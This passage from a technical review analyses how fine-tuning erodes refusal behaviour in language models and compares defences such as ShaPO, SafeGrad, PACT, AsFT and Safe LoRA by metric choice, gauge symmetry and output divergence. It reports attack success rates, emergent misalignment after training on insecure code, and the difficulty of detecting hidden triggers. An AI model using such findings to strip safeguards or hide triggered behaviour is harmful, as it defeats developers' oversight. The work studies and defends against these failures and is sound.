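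In the comparison with gradient ascent, all four of the new method's ability scores match those of a fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in another table, but the share of harmful responses is 3.0% in the comparison and 10.5% in the other table. At least one of the tables probably contains a copying error, and the two methods being compared may not have started from the same model.

Bach and colleagues base their approach on the finding that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss on harmful text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after LoRA training had a correlation of 0.995. This correlation doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the weights, but it was this high even though the training raised harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%.

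#### Making safety training flatter

Developers can also try to produce a model that tolerates later changes. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShaPO, which changes the safety training. Each of its sharpness-aware steps finds a small change to the weights that greatly increases the training loss, then updates the model to lower the loss with that change applied. ShaPO considers only changes to about 1% of the hidden units, those whose output weights best match a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers.

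The table gives attack success in percent for Llama-3-8B, as scored by one of the paper's two automatic judges. The last column is the average over four safety benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Weights that the small changes may affect | Prompts like the training data | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.57 | 28.78 |
| Randomly chosen units | 26.89 | 28.56 |
| All weights | 25.56 | 26.83 |
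| Selected units | 27.32 | 26.31 |

Selecting units beat using all weights by only 0.5 points on unfamiliar prompts and did worse on familiar ones. With the second judge, the advantage on unfamiliar prompts was 1.0 point. ShaPO did better when combined with a training method designed for noisy data, lowering average attack success on the unfamiliar prompts from 2.09% to 1.37%.

ShaPO measures the size of every change with the Euclidean metric, so this experiment compares places to apply a constraint, not metrics. ShaPO's choice of units also depends on the gauge. The matching score is an inner product with a unit's down column, so multiplying that column by 100 and dividing the up row by 100 can bring an irrelevant unit into the selected 1%.

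Yang and colleagues also found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 25.2 in the base model to 6.2 with ShaPO, while the safety win rate rose from 42.8% to 85.5%. The comparison included only four models, so it can't show that flatness made them safer. Losses often become flatter because the model fits them better, as in the example of easy refusals.

Seeking flatness during the later fine-tuning has worked less well. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared ASAM, an optimizer that seeks flat regions and corrects for simple rescalings, with ordinary LoRA. LoRA gave lower attack success in all twelve comparisons, which covered two model families, three levels of safety training and two amounts of data. For the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, attack success after 100 Alpaca instructions was 59.6% with full fine-tuning, 42.1% with ASAM and 11.0% with LoRA. After 5,000 instructions,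 it was 67.6%, 49.4% and 31.2%. LoRA doesn't use curvature, so restricting the update worked better here than seeking flatness. The paper attributes the benefits of both methods to lower sharpness in the last layers, but reports no sharpness measurements for these runs.

#### A Fisher method without gradients

A defence with "Fisher" in its name may not use the Fisher metric. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues studied guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. Fine-tuning IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless instructions cut the share of harmful prompts it refused from 85% to 0%. Adding a "Fisher-weighted" penalty to the same training kept that share at 75%. For another guard model, WildGuard, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6%.

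The weights in this penalty are average squared activations along chosen directions:

E[(Uᵀh)²]

where h is a layer's activation and the columns of U are the directions. No gradient appears in the formula, so it measures how active a direction is and not how much the model's answers depend on it. A direction with large activations that later layers ignore would receive a high weight.

The refusal figures also come from only 20 prompts, scored with a keyword search that is poorly suited to these models. By this measure, the unmodified LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts, and 90% of its outputs counted as ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues say that ablations isolate the contribution of each component, but they don't report a run with equal weights, which would show whether the weighting matters.

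### Testing the metric by itself

Of these experiments, the comparison with gradient ascent comes closest to directly comparing Euclidean and curvature-based constraints, but the shrinkage term prevents a clear answer. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same data with a penalty λδᵀGδ on the update δ, and change only G. One run would set G to the identity matrix, which gives the plain size penalty missing from the AsFT experiments. A second would use a Fisher matrix computed from safety prompts, and a third would use one computed from ordinary text. Tuning λ in each run to reach the same task accuracy would avoid mistaking a stronger penalty for a better metric.

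Repeating the runs from a rescaled copy of the model would also test the invariance. The Fisher penalty would be the same for the same change in behaviour, but Adam would follow a different path. To separate Adam's effect from the penalty's, one could train both copies without the penalty and compare their refusal rates.

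## What does comparing outputs instead of weights show?

The Fisher metric starts from a change in the weights and estimates its effect on a model's outputs. One can also compare models without using their weights, by giving them all the same prompts and comparing the probabilities of their answers. A symmetry leaves those probabilities unchanged by definition, so anything computed from them alone has the same value in every gauge.

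This remains true if each checkpoint is in a different gauge, where Fisher inner products fail. In the two-weight model, safety training raises the output by 0.32 and harmful fine-tuning then lowers it by 0.15. Rescaling only the aligned checkpoint made the weight vectors a and h point in almost exactly opposite directions, but the output changes stay the same. The comparison also works for models with different architectures if both can assign probabilities to the same text.

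### Refusal rates, divergences and log-likelihoods

The simplest output measure is the refusal rate, but it can miss damage that hasn't yet crossed a threshold. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing from 0.999 to 0.6 on every harmful prompt. The refusal rate stays at 100%, while the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities of refusing or complying rises from 0 to 0.50. But KL divergence over full responses would be very large if a model started refusing in French instead of English, even though the model would be just as safe.

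A theorem in *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with less forgetting, connects the two measures. For any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is a refusal, the average score changes by at most the average of √(2·KL) over the same prompts. If the divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, the refusal rate can't change by more than 20 percentage points. If the divergence is above 0.5 on every prompt, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer constrains anything. Long answers easily reach that level because divergence adds up over the tokens. If the first few words determine whether an answer is a refusal, one can apply the bound to those words alone.

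A third option is to fix a list of prompts x and answers y and record how probable each model finds the answers:

ℓ = (log p(y₁|x₁), …, log p(y_N|x_N))

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced such vectors for plain text and used 10,000 passages to place 1,018 models on a map, where models of the same family tend to cluster. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extended the method to answers given prompts and mapped 552 models. They subtract each vector's own average, which turns ℓ into ξ, and show that for similar models

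KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) ≈ ‖ξᵢ − ξⱼ‖² / (2N)

To see why, let Δ be log pⱼ(y) − log pᵢ(y), with the answers y drawn from model i. Model j's probabilities add up to 1, so E[e^Δ] = 1. Expanding the exponential to second order gives E[Δ] + ½E[Δ²] ≈ 0. The KL divergence is −E[Δ], so it is about half the average of Δ². Subtracting the average from Δ before squaring hardly changes this result, because E[Δ] is much smaller than a typical Δ when the models are close.

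Oyama and colleagues checked the formula against divergences estimated from answers that the models generated. The rank correlation was 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 in a separate test with 24.

Subtracting the average could be a serious mistake in a safety study. If the fixed answers are all refusals and fine-tuning makes each one less likely by the same factor, ξ doesn't change and the map shows no movement. The approximation fails because a list of refusals isn't a fair sample of what the damaged model would output. The study should keep the average as a separate number or include compliant answers in the list.

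### The link to the Fisher inner product

Comparing two small weight updates, u and v, by their effects on the model's outputs gives the same inner product as the Fisher metric, uᵀFv. This inner product is the average, over possible answers, of the change u makes to an answer's log-probability multiplied by the change v makes. The average must weight each answer by its probability under the starting model.

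This gives a low-compute way to estimate the Fisher cosine between two fine-tuning runs. The method samples answers from the starting model, records their log-likelihoods under all three models, subtracts the starting model's vector from the other two, and takes the ordinary cosine between the results. It requires neither gradients nor the random projection that made Springer and colleagues' overlap score depend on Euclidean length.

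For large updates, the Fisher cosine and the cosine between the actual output changes can have opposite signs, because the Fisher calculation is correct at the start of the path but doesn't describe the finished model. At (1, 1) in the two-weight model, the step (1.5, −1) raises the output by 0.5 to first order, so its Fisher cosine with the safety update is 1. But the step ends at (2.5, 0), where the output has fallen by 1 to 0. Safety training raised the output, so the cosine between the actual changes is −1.

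### Outputs settle while weights keep moving

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured distances between weights and between outputs during the training of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. Late in training, the squared distance between the weights at two steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them. The squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew roughly as that number raised to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared distance in weights but only about 1.6 times the squared distance in outputs.

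Kishino and colleagues suggest that the reason is permutation symmetry, which lets many weight settings produce the same outputs. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because training moves each hidden unit gradually and rarely swaps two units. A simpler explanation is that the training loss constrains the weights along directions that affect the outputs and lets them drift along the rest. Either way, distance in weight space is a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

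Their measurements also show that an output distance reveals little by itself. They report divergences in bits per byte, the extra bits needed to encode each byte of text with the wrong model. Models with 410 million weights that started from different random seeds were about 0.1 apart. The median was 0.40 between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and 0.44 between a model and its 8-bit quantized copy. These two medians are about the same on general text, even though fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and 8-bit copies usually behave much like the original.

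### Platonic task vectors

If a task changes the outputs of different models in the same way, one could compare and transfer the change without ever matching their weights. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, test this on vision-language models, which score how well an image fits a text label by the cosine between their embeddings. They choose N images and M labels for a task and record how fine-tuning changes each score:

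Dᵢⱼ = score after(image i, label j) − score before(image i, label j)

They call this N by M matrix a Universal Task Descriptor. Its shape doesn't depend on the architecture, so descriptors from different models can be compared entry by entry. The scores are the model's outputs, so symmetries don't change them, although they can change cosines between hidden activations.

Across six model families and eight tasks, descriptors had a mean cosine of 0.473 when different models were fine-tuned on the same task, and 0.227 when one model was fine-tuned on different tasks. The separation holds only on average, since the descriptors for two satellite-image tasks had a cosine of 0.573. A cosine of 0.473 is also far from full agreement. If each descriptor is a shared part of length s plus an unrelated part of length e, the expected cosine is s²/(s² + e²), so the unrelated part must be slightly longer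 than the shared one.

The shared part is still useful. To add a task to a new model, Park and Cho find the linear map of its image embeddings that best reproduces a descriptor, then merge that map into the model's last layer. Combining descriptors of two tasks from two other models raised accuracy from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and to 72.6% on the other. With the model's own descriptors, accuracy reached 83.6% and 76.7%. Random matrices of the same size lowered both to about 32%. In a separate test on different models with the same architecture, copying the weight updates directly had no effect, while descriptors raised accuracy by 21 and 16 points.

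Some of the agreement is expected, because every successful run has to raise the correct label's score. A descriptor built from the correct labels, without a model, would show how much agreement remains beyond that.

#### What a safety version would need to show

For language models, the rows could be prompts, the columns could be refusals and compliant answers, and each entry could be the change in an answer's log-probability per byte. A high cosine between two safety-trained models would show little, since all refusal training makes refusals more likely on harmful prompts. The similarity would also have to hold on cases the task definition doesn't settle, such as borderline requests and unfamiliar attacks, and exceed the models' similarity to one trained to refuse everything.

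A test of safety descriptors would also need a baseline for changes unrelated to safety. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization moved the log-likelihood vectors of randomly chosen models in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.67. Even a cosine of 0.6 between two safety descriptors could therefore come from an effect that isn't specific to safety. Harmful fine-tuning should produce a clearly negative cosine with safety training, which would be easier to interpret than the puzzling near-zero angles in weight space. Transferring the descriptor should make a second model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The image experiments already include the right control, a random descriptor of the same size.

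### Fine-tuning with a limit on output changes

Some defences penalize changes in the outputs instead of the weights. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the KL divergence between the outputs of the original aligned model and those of the model in training, measured on a small set of safety prompts. When the gradient of the user's task points against the gradient of this safety loss, it also removes the conflicting part of the task gradient.

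On Gemma-3-4B, with 5% to 25% harmful examples in the training data, SafeGrad lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 49.4% to 4.0%, while task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. The KL term matters most when safety data are scarce. With ten safety examples, it gave 4.6% unsafe answers, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training on the refusals. This is probably because the aligned model gives a probability for every possible next token, whereas a written refusal identifies only one.

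SafeGrad depends partly on the gauge because it uses a Euclidean projection to remove the conflicting part of the gradient. It measured a cosine between the task gradient and the safety gradient of 0.02 for harmless data and −0.16 for entirely harmful data. The second value is about 250 times the size of AsFT's 0.00063 cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction. In these measurements, the opposition between harmful training and safety appears in the gradient of a safety loss rather than in the difference between two released checkpoints.

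#### A comparison with weight-based defences

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares an output-based defence called PACT with *Safe LoRA* and AsFT. PACT looks for tokens to which an aligned model assigns higher probability than its base model does when answering harmful prompts. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide". During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes changes in the predictions for about 50 such tokens and leaves the rest mostly unconstrained.

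The table gives attack success in percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after LoRA training on data with 10% harmful examples.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | *Safe LoRA* | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0 | 95.0 | 70.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 94.5 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 87.0 | 9.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
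| Llama-3.2-1B, math | 77.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 86.0 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 14.5 |

PACT did best in every row, but it lowered task accuracy on Qwen by up to three points. The weight-based defences were erratic. With AsFT, 7% of attacks succeeded on one Llama model and 95% on another. The cause could be a penalty whose strength depends on the scale of the weights, or settings that suit one model better than another.

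The ablation shows that limiting output changes can also fail to stop attacks. On the news task, a penalty on the KL divergence over all tokens left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance gave 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the aligned model's predictions made without the user's prompt.

The original penalty compares the two models on the training data. In a harmful example, the aligned model predicts the next word of a harmful answer already under way, so its predictions show little sign of refusal. SafeGrad also uses a plain KL term, but measures it on separate safety prompts. The choice of data for measuring the divergence seems to matter as much as the method of measuring it.

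The same kind of penalty can also block useful learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. A KL penalty on the training data largely prevented this. But the models then struggled with a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's, because the penalty discourages good and bad changes alike. The paper also cites evidence that the misalignment returns after a little training without the penalty.

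#### Does divergence on one task predict damage elsewhere?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much performance the models lost on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image model and 71% in language models. It predicted forgetting better than measures of weight change did, including a Fisher-weighted distance.

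Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each figure comes from only six runs. None of these studies is mainly about refusals. To find out whether fine-tuning has harmed safety, a developer should measure the divergence on harmful prompts, where the theorem in *TMS* applies directly.

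### Do refusals survive fine-tuning in some form?

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, which measured curvature before and after harmless fine-tuning, also includes tests that depend much less on weight coordinates. It argues that fine-tuning leaves a model's internal recognition of harmful requests intact and disrupts only the last step, which turns that recognition into refusal.

One test is activation patching. The researchers run the safe and the damaged model on the same harmful prompt, copy the residual stream after one layer from the safe model into the damaged one, and let the damaged model finish. They measure the margin between the scores of refusal and compliance words at the first position of the answer. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin.

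That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying the state after the final layer copies almost everything that determines the next word. Only a normalization and the output matrix remain, and if those were identical in both models, the result would be exactly 100% wherever the damage occurred. The smaller effects of patching earlier layers are more informative, but they could also arise because the patch covers only one position, so later layers still use the damaged model's representation of the rest of the prompt.

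Patching also requires a common gauge. If someone rotated one model's residual stream, its answers would stay the same, but its activations could no longer be patched correctly into the other model.

The recovery tests measure only behaviour. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken the models' refusals, training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This fits the idea that the fine-tuned models had kept most of what they needed to refuse, but the natural control would be to train the base model on the same ten examples. If it also learned to refuse, fast recovery would not show that anything had survived. The 0% rate could also come from refusing too much, which the paper's knowledge tests wouldn't detect.

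Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000. Any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal, so part of this effect doesn't depend on safety training. But the prefix worked much better in the model with more safety training, which suggests that some of that training remained.

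These results suggest that much of the damage lies in the first few words. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so one could test this by comparing the divergence at the first few positions with the divergence after a refusal has begun. Wang and colleagues found something similar. When they raised the scores of their 50 safety tokens by a constant, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had no such effect. Suppressing the safety tokens increased attack success only to 41.5%, so these tokens are enough to produce refusals, but the model can often refuse without them.

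### What output comparisons miss

An output comparison covers only the prompts someone chose. Oyama and colleagues note that changing the prompt template can also move a model's position on the map.

Rare failures are the hardest problem. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, a test with 500 random requests has a 61% chance of finding no failure. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 requests. Any practical number of random prompts could miss a hidden trigger phrase. The weights determine how the model behaves even on prompts that nobody has tried, but no current method can reliably read that behaviour from them.

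An output distance also doesn't identify which weights to protect. A divergence of 0.5 on harmful prompts could come from one layer or from all of them. To reduce it, a developer has to take a gradient step, and the result again depends on the optimizer's coordinates. Running the original model alongside the new one also uses more graphics memory. In one comparison, SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours with the KL term and 14.4 without it, while plain fine-tuning used 7.3.

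### Activations have coordinates too

Activation directions look like a compromise between weights and outputs, because they are closer to behaviour than weights are and still show where in the model something happens. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts the directions involved in refusal and distorts their geometry. Preserving that geometry during training kept attack success close to that of the original aligned model.

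But cosines between activations can also depend on the gauge. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, replaces a hidden layer's activations h with Dh and the next weight matrix W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix. The output stays the same, but D can change the angles between activations, just as a stretch changes the angles between weight updates.

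Cain applied such maps to two small image classifiers. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. About eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours remained the same.

How much a symmetry can change a cosine depends on where in the language model the cosine is measured. The normalization before each block rules out stretching the residual stream unevenly but allows rotations, which preserve cosines. The known symmetries therefore don't change the cosine between two refusal directions in the residual stream, provided both come from models in the same gauge. Inside an attention head, any invertible map can act on the value vectors, so cosines there can change almost arbitrarily. Cosines in the normalized copy of the residual stream are also unreliable, because the normalization gains can be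 rescaled if the next matrix is rescaled to compensate.

Even in the residual stream, the Euclidean metric is a choice. A few coordinates with very large activations can dominate a cosine whether or not later layers respond to them. The product wᵀv of an activation direction v and the weights w applied to it avoids this problem. Under Cain's map, v becomes Dv and w becomes D⁻ᵀw, so wᵀv does not change. It measures how strongly the next layer responds to the direction, while the cosine only measures how similar two directions are in the stored coordinates.
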